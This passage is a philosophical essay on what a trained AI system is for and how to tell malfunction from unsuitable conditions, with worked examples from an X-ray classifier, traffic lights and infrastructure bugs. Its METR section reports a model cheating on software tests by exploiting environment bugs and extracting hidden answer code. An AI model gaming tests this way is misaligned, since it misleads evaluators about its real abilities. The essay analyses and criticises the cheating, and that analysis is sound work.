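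The opposing view, which Manganini calls evolutionary, applies selected-effects theory to tools regardless of what anyone intended. On this view, one could argue that high-heeled shoes are for oppressing the people who wear them, if the style has lasted because it restricts their movements. The two views usually agree, because designers discard prototypes that don't do what they want. They are more likely to disagree about trained systems such as the corner-mark classifier, which the company chose for its scores.

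The best argument for intention is that it explains what counts as a malfunction. Saul Kripke pointed out that a programmer might deliberately exploit the fact that wires melt, so a machine that looks broken to everyone else is working perfectly for him. Manganini gives the example of planned obsolescence, where a manufacturer designs a phone to fail early so that people buy another. The failing phone is doing what its designer intended. Examining the phone therefore cannot show whether it has malfunctioned, just as reading a classifier's weights cannot show whether the classifier has.

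Software engineers write their intentions down as a functional specification, a statement of what a program must do that leaves open how it does it. For example, two programs can find the greatest common divisor of some numbers by different routes and in different languages, yet meet the same specification. Manganini's main example is a set of traffic lights where two roads cross. The designer wants vehicles to get across safely, and specifies:

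always (North = red or East = red).

Engineers can test the lights against this condition or have a program search every state the lights could reach for one that violates it.

Two philosophers of computer science, Raymond Turner and Giuseppe Primiero, explain why such a statement sets the standard for the machine. Turner observes that the same sentence can describe a machine or prescribe what it should do. Before the machine is built, the sentence is a prescription, so if the lights later behave differently, the lights are wrong. If the engineers discover that they overlooked a case, they write a better specification, and the old sentence then only describes how the machine used to behave. Primiero arranges a computer system in levels, from the designer's intention down through the specification, algorithm, program and machine code to the hardware. Each level sets the standard for the one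 below it, so a program is correct if it carries out its algorithm, and the algorithm is correct if it meets the specification.

This scheme is hard to apply to trained networks. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a learned model has no specification level of its own, because its behaviour results from running the training program on the training sample. They therefore treat the sample, the training program and the model as one system. The company's instruction to flag pneumonia would then apply to that whole system, and the classifier that learned the corner mark would be evidence that the system had failed.

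Another philosopher, Hurshman, concludes that intentionalists can't attribute functions to trained systems. According to Manganini, Hurshman takes a leading version of the view to require that designers have justified beliefs about how their product does its job, which the designers of an opaque network lack. Manganini replies that not every trained system is opaque. The requirement also seems too strict. Companies sold aspirin as a painkiller for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and its function was surely to relieve pain throughout that time.

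### Whether a specification can fix its own meaning

Manganini's own objection to Turner and Primiero starts from a puzzle that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well, where

x ⊕ y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. A sceptic asks what fact about this person makes it true that she meant addition all along. Her past answers don't make it true. If she once gave herself a rule in words, the sceptic can ask the same question about the words. He concludes there is no such fact.

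The same argument applies to the traffic lights. "Red", "or" and "always" in the specification mean what they do only because its author meant them that way. Turner and Primiero both rely on what the author meant. If there is no fact about what the author meant, there is no fact about which function the lights carry out, and further testing won't help because there is nothing for it to discover. In CoinRun, the training levels fitted both getting the coin and going right, but the designers could at least say which they had wanted. Kripke's sceptic denies that even the designers' words pick out one rule.

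The objection doesn't favour any other standard, because it would also leave a user's complaint without a definite meaning. Kripke responded to the sceptic by appealing to agreement within a community. On his account, we can properly say that someone means addition when her answers match other people's in enough cases. Manganini similarly bases an artefact's function on convergence among the people who use it. She still relies on their purposes, which she thinks they can have without meaning anything by a symbol. It isn't clear that this answers the sceptic, who could also ask which of many rules a pedestrian's wish for a "safe" crossing follows in situations the pedestrian has never considered.

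But the argument does show a practical weakness in relying on intention, because specifications leave cases open. "Flag pneumonia" doesn't specify whether to flag a patient who has nearly recovered. If the designers never thought about such patients, their answer now will be a new decision rather than a report of what they originally meant.

### What the users converge on

*A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts* (Buda and Primiero, 2023) proposes an alternative theory of "User Levels". Its users include designers, developers, manufacturers and policymakers as well as the people who operate the system. On this theory, the specification records the uses on which these people have converged, rather than governing everything below it. An artefact is correct when all their uses of it and all their requests of it converge.

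Manganini illustrates the theory with a fault in traffic lights. One light starts staying red a few seconds too long, so both roads briefly have a red light. Pedestrians notice and begin to cross during those seconds. This is a glitch if judged by the designer's intention, because the lights were meant for vehicles. On the User Levels theory, the pedestrians' purpose also counts, and the lights are still working correctly because the specification requires at least one red light and doesn't forbid two. If the habit spreads far enough, the designer may rewrite the specification to include it.

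The theory's strength is that software does change in this way. Buda and colleagues compare two events from the year 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi took up painting with the line and fill tools in Excel, a spreadsheet program. Onel de Guzman created the ILOVEYOU virus, which stole passwords and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. By the software's original specification, both were errors of much the same kind. But Excel's developers later improved the drawing tools and promoted their use, whereas the software's makers responded to the virus by blocking macros (small programs inside documents) that came from the internet. On the User Levels theory, a use that the specification doesn't mention becomes an error only once the specification explicitly forbids it.

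Users can want incompatible things. Manganini describes the specification as a collection of "maximally consistent" uses, meaning a set to which nobody could add another use without contradiction, but there can be several such sets. Suppose the radiologists want at most 50 flagged X-rays a day, the hospital's managers want the classifier to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, and everyone wants results within a minute. If catching 95% takes 80 flags a day, the first two requests conflict. The 50-flag limit and the one-minute limit then form one maximal set, and the 95% target and the one-minute limit form another. The theory doesn't determine which set is the specification. Someone with authority has to decide, just as someone had to decide that password thieves don't count among the users whose requests matter. The specification therefore still depends on someone's intention, though it may be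 the hospital's rather than the designer's.

### Sorting the errors of a learning system

Even if convergence can't settle every conflict, the theory helps investigators describe errors. Buda and colleagues first classify errors by where they arise. Design errors are faults in the training sample or the training program, such as missing data or contradictory settings. Prediction errors are mismatches between the model's output and the truth. Some will always remain, because the inputs rarely determine the right answer completely. Justification errors occur when the model gives the right answer for a bad reason. For example, one classifier told wolves from dogs by the background, because its training pictures often showed wolves in snow.

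The corner-mark classifier makes errors of justification at the first hospital even when its answers are right. At the second hospital, where the mark is missing, it makes errors of prediction. Both result from an error of design, because the training sample contained too few X-rays showing the mark without the disease or the disease without the mark. An investigator who looked only at accuracy would think the problem began at the second hospital.

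Buda and colleagues then add two errors that depend on what people want from the system. In an implementation miscomputation, some part of the system carries out the designer's intentions badly, whether the measure is accuracy or fairness. In an instruction miscomputation, the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or knows. They tested Microsoft's Bing Image Creator between August 2024 and May 2025. Requests for a person holding a spoon or a fork produced realistic and varied people. Requests for a person holding a knife produced male cartoon figures, including a tomato, holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" brought back realistic pictures.

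Buda and colleagues class the knife pictures as both instruction errors and implementation errors. The instruction error is clear, because the user asked for a knife. The implementation error is more debatable. They attribute the odd results to automatic measures against violent or racially biased images. If the designers wanted those measures, replacing the knife with a spoon carried out one of their intentions while frustrating another. So before an investigator can call something an implementation error, she has to say which of the designers' aims she is measuring it against.

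### What the system does now

Accounts based on intention or use require finding out what people wanted. Other accounts depend only on the system as it is, so they would suit an outsider who has a copy of a model but no access to its makers or its training record.

Suppose an engineer who follows Cummins switches off one unit of the X-ray classifier and its accuracy falls from 91% to 74%. The drop is good evidence of what the unit contributes to the classifier, which is all Cummins means by its function, and she doesn't need the training history to find it. But if the file is later damaged and switching off the unit makes no difference, then on this account the unit no longer has a function, so it can't be malfunctioning. The same problem arises for the heart with a hole in its septum. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, cites this as an influential objection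 to causal-role theories. The engineer could compare the damaged file with an intact copy, but she would need a reason to treat the intact copy as the standard. The obvious reasons are that training produced it or that the company approved it.

Organizational accounts such as Barandiaran's, which tie functions to an organism's maintenance of itself, are better at explaining malfunction in living things. A heart that stops pumping threatens its own existence, because it depends on the body it keeps alive. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online discussion between Ramana, Steve and John, Steve similarly distinguishes a function that a thing has "for itself", because the system somehow benefits, from the function of a hammer, which depends on people's intentions.

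A trained policy is more like the hammer. The X-ray classifier's weights stay the same whether its answers are right or wrong, and the answers don't themselves keep the disk intact or the power on. A useful classifier does earn money that pays for its servers, but the company is what maintains itself this way, so the classifier's function within that arrangement would be to earn money. It could perform that function while missing pneumonia, as long as customers kept paying.

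In the same dialogue, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a standard based on compression. Sometimes the shortest program that generates a set of data has the form

find the *x* that maximises objective(*x*), subject to constraints(*x*).

If a program of this form is much shorter than any other, Wentworth says the data are well modelled as having been optimised for that objective. His example is the weights of a network trained to play Go. Listing every weight would take a very long message, but a description of the network's architecture and the score that training maximised would let the recipient recover much of the pattern, leaving some random variation.

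It is easier to see how this would work with a classifier's answers than with its weights. Suppose the X-ray classifier has examined 1,000 X-rays from both hospitals and flagged about half. Listing its answers takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that stating an objective takes 100 bits, after which one has to list the exceptions. If the classifier departs from the objective in a share *e* of cases, listing them takes about 1,000 × H(*e*) bits, where

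H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

If "flag pneumonia" mispredicts 20% of the classifier's answers, recording the exceptions takes 722 bits, for a total of 822. If "flag the corner mark" mispredicts 2%, the exceptions take 141 bits, for a total of 241. Both descriptions save space, but the second saves far more, so by this standard the classifier is for flagging the mark.

The proposal allows for some failure, because it counts the 2% of exceptions as mistakes. But it can't account for frequent failure. In this example, once a classifier departs from an objective in more than about 32% of cases, describing it by that objective no longer saves any space. Under the proposal, a pneumonia detector that was wrong 40% of the time would have no function to fail at, but a hospital would say it was failing badly.

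Steve objected that a rock also compresses well if one knows the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed, yet a rock isn't for anything. Wentworth answered that one should count only the extra compression that an objective provides, given what the observer already knows. This excludes the rock, but it makes function depend partly on the observer's knowledge. Steve also wondered whether the proposal captured the idea that a heart is *supposed* to pump. His doubt seems justified, because a good summary of what a system does helps predict its behaviour but doesn't explain why a departure from the summary should be a fault in the system rather than in the summary.

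### Weights that arise by chance

Much of the appeal of accounts that ignore history comes from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. In it, a creature called Swampman forms by chance and matches Davidson atom for atom. Selected-effects theory implies that Swampman's heart isn't for pumping blood, and Millikan accepts this. On theories that base the content of thoughts on such functions, Swampman's thoughts aren't about anything either.

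Suppose a random-number generator fills a file with weights that happen to match the X-ray classifier's exactly. The two files would produce the same output for every X-ray. By the standard of training history, only the trained file has a function. By the compression standard, both have the same function, and by Cummins's standard, both do once the hospital installs them in the same system. By the standard of intention, the chance file has no function until a company adopts it as a pneumonia detector.

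Ramana, in the dialogue with Steve and Wentworth, thinks the historical verdict misses the point. On his view, evolution explains how something as improbable as a heart came to exist, but what makes the heart for pumping is a different question. Abram Demski summarises David Papineau's reply in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. A theory of this kind is like the discovery that water is H₂O, which we don't refute by imagining another liquid that behaves just like water. The reply is quite persuasive for the chance file, which nobody will ever come across.

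Demski offers another. Even if Swampman's first thoughts had no content, his brain would soon start correcting them against his surroundings, and they would acquire a history. Fixed weights don't learn, so the chance file wouldn't acquire a history this way. But if the hospital tried the file, found it accurate and ordered copies, the copies would exist because the original had worked, which is the kind of history Millikan requires.

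Ignoring history also creates a problem. Demski points out that gas particles bounce through so many arrangements that they will eventually spell "1+1=2" somewhere, and a theory based only on structure implies that this is meaningful. He regards the choice between history and structure as open. One commenter on his essay suggests that meaning requires one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it. Swampman has both, while the gas has neither. On this suggestion, the chance file would resemble the gas while unread, and Swampman once the hospital was running it.

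Hundertmark raises a harder problem for theories of function that don't appeal to history. He argues that they all rely on dispositions, facts about what a thing would do in certain conditions, and that the choice of conditions matters. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, even though it won't dissolve in water, because the film isn't part of the standard conditions for solubility. Someone who explains functions by dispositions must use either the actual conditions or standard ones.

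Suppose the second hospital, with its darker scanner, installs the chance file, and the file starts clearing patients who have pneumonia. If we judge the file's dispositions by the scanner actually in use, it has no disposition to find pneumonia there, so it lacks that function and isn't failing. Hundertmark makes the same complaint about theories on which an animal's visual states would lose their content if it were blindfolded. If we judge the file by a standard scanner instead, something has to make one scanner standard. The first hospital's scanner is the natural choice for the trained file, which learned from that scanner's images, but the chance file never learned from any images. Hundertmark argues that standard conditions for living things depend on design and selection, so a theory that appeals to such conditions still relies on history.

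Hundertmark's argument concerns the content of mental states, but it also applies to functions. He allows that somebody might find an account of standard conditions that avoids history, or might base functions on what things of a type can do instead of on the individual item. The dilemma is easier to answer for a tool, because the hospital can state which scanner the file is for, regardless of where the weights came from. Hundertmark could fairly reply that this is design, and so history, but it is the history of somebody's decision, not of the weights. The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for Cummins's account and probably for Wentworth's, but much less of one for intention and use.

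### One model, three time horizons

The choice of standard can greatly change a measurement. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated at software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same equipment. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

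METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that an earlier test gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore behind Mythos Preview under the first treatment and far ahead of it under the third.

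An example with invented numbers shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length:

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheats | Failures | Success rate if cheats fail | Success rate without cheats | Success rate if cheats succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
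| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

If we draw straight lines between these points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, the success rate falls to 50% at about 10 hours when we count cheats as failures and at about 28 hours when we discard them. When we count cheats as successes, the rate never falls to 50%, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task. Discarding the cheats also leaves only four runs at 64 hours. It likewise left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, so METR had little data on long tasks even before discarding any runs.

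Counting cheating as failure judges the model by what the task writers intended, while counting it as success accepts whatever passes the scoring program. Judging by training history would also count it as success if training had rewarded any solution that passed. Discarding the runs with cheating can overstate the model's ability, because it may cheat most on tasks that it can't solve honestly. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

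Other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, led METR to believe overall that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Which standard answers which question

There may be no single right answer about what a tool is for. Steve gives the example of a hammer that its owner now uses only as a doorstop. He thinks most philosophers would say there is no deep fact about whether the hammer's function has changed, though few would say this about a heart. Ramana disagrees, and says the hammer was always a doorstop as well. A trained model differs from a hammer because its training is on record, whatever anyone now wants from it. But people ask about a model's function for different reasons,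 so the standard for judging its function should depend on why they are asking.

Someone who wants to explain why a system behaves as it does should use its training history, because training shaped the behaviour. To explain how the system produces the behaviour now, she should use Cummins's causal roles. A compressed description may help her predict what the system will do next. None of these explanations depends on whether anyone approves of the behaviour. The corner-mark classifier flags the mark because doing so lowered its loss, which would be true even if the company were happy with the behaviour.

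Engineers repairing a system should aim to restore its intended function, in the latest version that the provider and the users have agreed on. Training history is the wrong standard for repair, because the corner-mark classifier already does what training favoured and so would need none. Once the intended function is settled, causal roles help the engineers find the part to change, and the training record helps them choose new data. If the company and the hospital still want different things, they have to resolve this before the work begins, because retraining cannot meet both a limit of 50 flags a day and a target that requires 80.

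Blame should depend more on what the provider told people the system was for, and any other use it knew about and accepted, than on its private intentions. If the company secretly meant its classifier only for the first hospital but sold it everywhere as a pneumonia detector, it should answer for what it sold. Training history matters here as evidence of what the company could have found out. Clear instructions also matter. METR notes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer who never ruled out a shortcut has a weaker complaint against the supplier of a model that took it.

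In many bad arguments about AI failures, people answer one of these questions with the standard for another. "The model only did what we trained it to do" may explain a failure, but it doesn't excuse the company, which chose the training. The company may also have good reason to repair a model that didn't do what it intended, but the intention doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did.

A function can meet any of these standards without being worth performing. If GPT-5.6 Sol's training rewarded passing tests by any means, its cheating may be performing the function that training gave it. That would give OpenAI a reason to change the training, but it would not make the cheating acceptable.

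## Telling malfunction from unsuitable conditions

Once an investigator knows what the X-ray classifier is for, and by whose standard she is judging it, she can ask why it failed at the second hospital. She should ask three questions in this order:

1. Is the running copy faithful to the weights and the data pipeline that the company released?
2. If so, were normal conditions present, meaning the conditions that explain how the classifier used to succeed?
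3. If they were, was the failure a malfunction or a miss that the function tolerates?

The order matters because a damaged copy can fail in any conditions, so she can learn little from its errors about the second hospital's patients. She also can't say how many misses are tolerable until she knows the conditions, since even a good classifier will miss more cases when the images are poor.

### Whether the running copy is faithful

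Before the network receives an X-ray, other programs convert the scanner's file, resize the image and adjust its brightness. A fault in this data pipeline can make an undamaged network give bad answers. *DataExposer* (Galhotra, Fariha and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a health-monitoring system that expects patients' weights in pounds but receives them in kilograms. It also cites a study of 112 serious incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud services, in which 21% of the bugs came from inconsistent assumptions about data formats.

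The investigator can check the weights with a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly differ if the file has changed. To check the rest of the system, she can run the same stored X-rays through the hospital's installation and the company's, then compare the answers patient by patient. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because two systems can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

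Some philosophers doubt that software itself can malfunction in the way other tools do. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes dysfunction from misfunction. An item dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type, as when an old, cracked windscreen wiper cleans poorly. An item misfunctions if it can do its job but has a harmful side effect that other items don't have, such as a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user.

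Copies of a program don't wear out the way wipers do. They all contain the same instructions, so Floridi and colleagues argue that no copy can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault. If every copy does the wrong thing, they blame the design. In their example, a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Every copy adds correctly, so no copy dysfunctions, and the mistake is the programmer's. They conclude that software as a type cannot dysfunction, and that Millikan was wrong to say that every functional category can have defective members.

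On this view, the corner-mark classifier does not dysfunction, because every copy relies on the mark. Its training was at fault. This reasonably describes the file, but the hospital uses a running system, and two systems running the same file can differ in reliability. Floridi and colleagues would attribute the difference to the hardware or to other software, such as the compiler that translates a program into machine instructions. They may be right about the cause, but the less reliable system still meets their definition of dysfunction, which is being less reliable than others of its type. Their claim therefore depends on treating the software separately from the system that runs it. They acknowledge that the verdict depends on the level at which we describe an artefact.

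Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three bugs intermittently made the answers of the company's Claude models worse between August and early September 2025. Anthropic says the bugs were in its infrastructure, the hardware and software that serve the models to users.

One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. When it began on 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers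 while others got none.

Another fault was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. Some people who asked questions in English may have found Thai characters in the reply. The wrong setting affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The remaining fault was a compiler bug, exposed by new code for choosing tokens. An operation meant to find the most probable tokens quickly sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic does not give the share of requests that either fault affected.

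The compiler bug shows how an intact network can seem to lack knowledge it has. Suppose a network gives "Canberra", the correct answer, a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and everything else 0.02. If the program that processes these probabilities drops the most probable token and rescales the rest, the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.08/0.10, or 80%, and the user will probably see "Sydney".

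The routing fault is harder to classify, because the servers may have been working as configured but received requests meant for other servers. In that case, each server was in unsuitable conditions, but the system as a whole malfunctioned, because part of its job is to send requests to the right server.

Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. Suppose a fault lowers the success rate from 90% to 60% on the requests it affects. The overall rate falls by 4.8 percentage points if the fault affects 16% of requests, but by only 0.24 points if it affects 0.8%. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about one point, so the test would probably miss the smaller fall. A good average therefore doesn't show that every request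 reached a faithful copy.

### What counts as normal conditions

If the copy is faithful, the investigator looks at the conditions. Any claim about what a thing can do assumes some background conditions, as with Hundertmark's wrapped sugar cube. Millikan complains that philosophers often call these conditions "normal" without saying what makes them normal.

Millikan defines normal conditions by history. For a mouse, they are something like the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive. She rejects three other definitions. Defining normal conditions as those in which a thing works properly is circular. They can't be average conditions, because the average place in the universe is almost empty and close to absolute zero, and the average situation of mice would change if somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space. They can't be ideal conditions either,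 because for a mouse those would include a world without cats.

Suitable conditions for the classifier are those that held when it gave correct answers in training and that help explain why those answers were correct. If it judges by the texture of the lungs, these conditions include enough contrast for the texture to be visible.

For a tool, the designer can also specify the conditions. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen quote Baker's definition, which counts a failure as a malfunction only if a competent operator was using the artefact in conditions it was designed for. Jansen treats a function as one of doing something in a certain situation. A car chained to a heavy block of concrete won't move, but this isn't a malfunction, because no car has the function of driving while chained to concrete. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug does have a malfunction, even if nobody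 wants to drive it, because it wouldn't start if somebody tried. Likewise, a damaged copy of the classifier is defective even before anyone uses it on a patient.

Engineers often describe unfamiliar inputs as "out of distribution". Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) report in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no generally agreed, precise definition. Roughly, it describes how far an input departs from the training data, not whether normal conditions are absent. For example, every X-ray in a classifier's training set is older than the finished classifier, so every new X-ray is out of distribution by date. That doesn't make conditions abnormal, because the date has no part in explaining the classifier's success.

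A rare condition can still be a normal one. Millikan points out that most of an animal's distraction displays may fail to distract the predator. The ones that succeeded explain why the behaviour exists, even if they were few. Similarly, suppose 3% of the training patients had an enlarged heart but no pneumonia, and the network learned from their images to rely on the lungs instead of heart size. If 30% of the second hospital's patients are like this, the distribution has shifted a great deal, but towards conditions that helped make the classifier good. If it does badly on these patients, the investigator can't attribute the failure to how many of them there are and has to look for another cause.

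Engineers also sort distribution shifts by which probabilities change. Here *x* is the X-ray and *y* is the diagnosis:

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p(x)* | *p(y\|x)* | More X-rays come from elderly patients |
| Label shift | *p(y)* | *p(x\|y)* | Pneumonia is more common |
| Concept shift | *p(y\|x)* | Not necessarily anything | Doctors start to count milder cases as pneumonia |

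The type of shift doesn't determine whether a failure is a malfunction. Sinha and colleagues give an example of concept shift in which a delivery drone's motors slowly wear out, so its learned model, though intact, no longer predicts how the drone will move. A system can also fail without any shift if its training data included too few examples of some rare input.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish the conditions a system is designed for, called its operational design domain, from the conditions its model has learned to handle. A rare European road sign may appear in so few training images that a car's model never learns it. The sign is then out of distribution for the model but still within the car's operational design domain. Judged by what the developers intended, the conditions were suitable and the car should have recognised the sign.

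To find out which conditions matter, the investigator can change them one at a time. She might take X-rays from the first hospital, where the classifier is 92% accurate, and change only the date. If accuracy stays at 92%, the date is irrelevant. She might then go back to the original X-rays and reduce only the contrast, to match the second hospital's scanner. If accuracy falls to 79%, the classifier needs the original contrast. Galhotra and colleagues automate a similar procedure. Their program compares a dataset on which a system works with one on which it fails, changes the properties that differ, and checks whether the failure goes away. It found the causes of failure in three real applications with fewer than five changes each.

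They use "malfunction" for any score worse than a chosen threshold, such as an error rate above 15%, whatever the cause. Their program can show that low contrast caused the errors, but someone still has to decide whether the images or the system should have been different.

### Misses that the function tolerates

Floridi and colleagues say that a good anti-aircraft missile is functioning properly even though it sometimes misses, whereas one that cannot hit the targets it was designed for is dysfunctional. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car, but it is defective because it fails more often than a sound motor would. A single failure or success is therefore weak evidence about whether a system is malfunctioning, and the investigator should look at how often it fails.

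The distinction between "did not" and "cannot" is harder to apply to a classifier. With fixed weights and no random steps, it gives the same answer to the same X-ray every time, so it can't correctly classify any X-ray it got wrong. But its function is to sort patients in general, not to classify each particular patient correctly.

Suppose the classifier has always caught 80% of pneumonia cases. Among 100 new patients with pneumonia, we would expect it to miss about 20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Missing 23 would need no explanation, but 35 is almost four standard deviations above the expected number, so the investigator should look again for a fault in the copy or a change in the conditions.

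What counts as tolerable also depends on the standard. If the standard is the training history, missing one case in five is tolerable, because that is how well the classifier did when the company chose it. But if the company promised to catch 95% of cases, the classifier falls short at both hospitals, and nothing that happened at the second hospital explains why. Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction by what one can "justifiably" expect, but they put off a fuller account of what justifies an expectation.

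### How much of the failure has each cause

An investigator may find that one failure has several causes. Suppose the classifier is 92% accurate at the first hospital and 78% accurate at the second. Its weights match the company's, but the second hospital's software adjusts image brightness differently from the company's released pipeline. An engineer restores the company's preprocessing and runs the second hospital's X-rays again, and accuracy rises to 90%. Of the 14 points lost, 12 therefore come from the pipeline and 2 from the new patients. The installed system was malfunctioning, although its network was intact.

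The remaining 2 points may not indicate any fault. Suppose that, with the old preprocessing, the classifier catches 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients at both hospitals. If a share *s* of patients have pneumonia, its accuracy is

0.80*s* + 0.95(1 − *s*) = 0.95 − 0.15*s*.

Accuracy is 92% if a fifth of the patients have pneumonia, as at the first hospital, and 90% if a third do, as at the second. This is a pure label shift. The classifier handles sick and healthy patients as well as before, but it makes more mistakes on sick patients, and the second hospital has a higher proportion of them. These misses are compatible with its function if catching 80% of pneumonia cases was already acceptable. If each hospital had tested only 500 X-rays, a 2-point difference could also easily be due to chance.

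The engineer would have got slightly different figures if she had run the first hospital's X-rays through the second hospital's preprocessing:

| | Released preprocessing | Second hospital's preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital's patients | 92% | 82% |
| Second hospital's patients | 90% | 78% |

In this example, the altered preprocessing lowers the share of pneumonia cases caught from 80% to 58%, and the share of healthy patients cleared from 95% to 88%. The drop is larger for sick patients, who make up a larger share of patients at the second hospital, so the altered preprocessing lowers overall accuracy by 12 points there but would lower it by only 10 at the first. The 12-point figure is the relevant one for the second hospital because a repair would raise accuracy there by that amount.

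Engineers often need such an estimate before they have correct labels for the new data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) provide a method for this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They separate changes in the population from changes in how a data pipeline records it, then reproduce both in older data with known labels. They reproduce a pipeline fault by applying it to the old records, and a population change by reweighting those records. For example, if elderly patients made up 30% of the old records but make up 60% of the new ones, each old record of an elderly patient counts twice (0.60/0.30).

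They then run the model on the adjusted records with and without the fault. The difference between the two scores is the estimated gain from repairing the fault. In the hospital example, a perfect estimate would be 90 − 78 = 12 points.

One of their examples shows why it is important to know which kind of change occurred. A model predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service, and the researchers estimate its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of its warnings are right with how many departures it catches. In one version, more of the users are inactive. In another, the pipeline fails to merge two tables and so records many active users as inactive. The table gives the average error in the estimated score under different assumptions:

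| What had really changed | Assuming no change in the score | Assuming a change in population | Assuming a change in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The pipeline | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The pipeline fault also looks like a concept shift. Many users with no recorded activity are in fact active, so users in this group are less likely to leave than before, even though the relation between real activity and leaving hasn't changed. An investigator who looked only at the recorded data could wrongly conclude that users' behaviour had changed.

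Leest and colleagues tested their method on twelve public datasets and three further prediction tasks. When values were missing from the twelve datasets, reproducing both the population change and the fault gave an average error of 1.70 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. The error was 2.54 points when they reproduced only the population change, 2.69 with only the fault, and 3.38 when they assumed that accuracy had stayed the same. For every combination of dataset, fault type and measure, accounting for the current population also improved the average estimate of how much a repair would help. Estimates of current performance did not always improve. For example, on loan default data with missing values, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate of F1.

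A large fault in the pipeline may do little harm. In one week of the streaming example, a table merge failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. In another week, replacing increasingly out-of-date records with fresh ones would have lowered F1, because the model would have caught fewer departures. Restoring a system to its released state therefore doesn't always improve its results, so finding that a copy differs from the released system isn't enough to show that the difference caused the failure.

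The researchers introduced the faults themselves, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had already identified them. Real incidents are likely to be messier. When the researchers combined four faults and identified only some of them, the average error fell as they identified more.

Their method also doesn't determine where the system ends. A scanner that produces dark images changes how the hospital records its patients, so their division puts it in the pipeline. A company that sold only the classifier would call the scanner part of the surroundings. The investigator has to decide where the system ends before she starts, preferably from what the company said it was supplying.

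### Whether an undamaged copy can malfunction

Paul Davies argued in 2000 that historical theories explain malfunction no better than Cummins's theory does. His argument is roughly this: selection favoured hearts that could pump, and if a heart must have that capacity to belong to the selected type, a heart that can't pump doesn't belong to it, so it has no function that it could fail to perform.

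Millikan can reply that an item belongs to its family because it descends from earlier copies, whatever it can do, so a diseased heart is still a heart. Likewise, a damaged classifier file is a bad copy of the released file if most of its weights still depend on the original. If an error replaced every weight with a random number, the file would no longer be a copy. No sharp line separates bad copies from files that aren't copies, but many cases of damage are clear.

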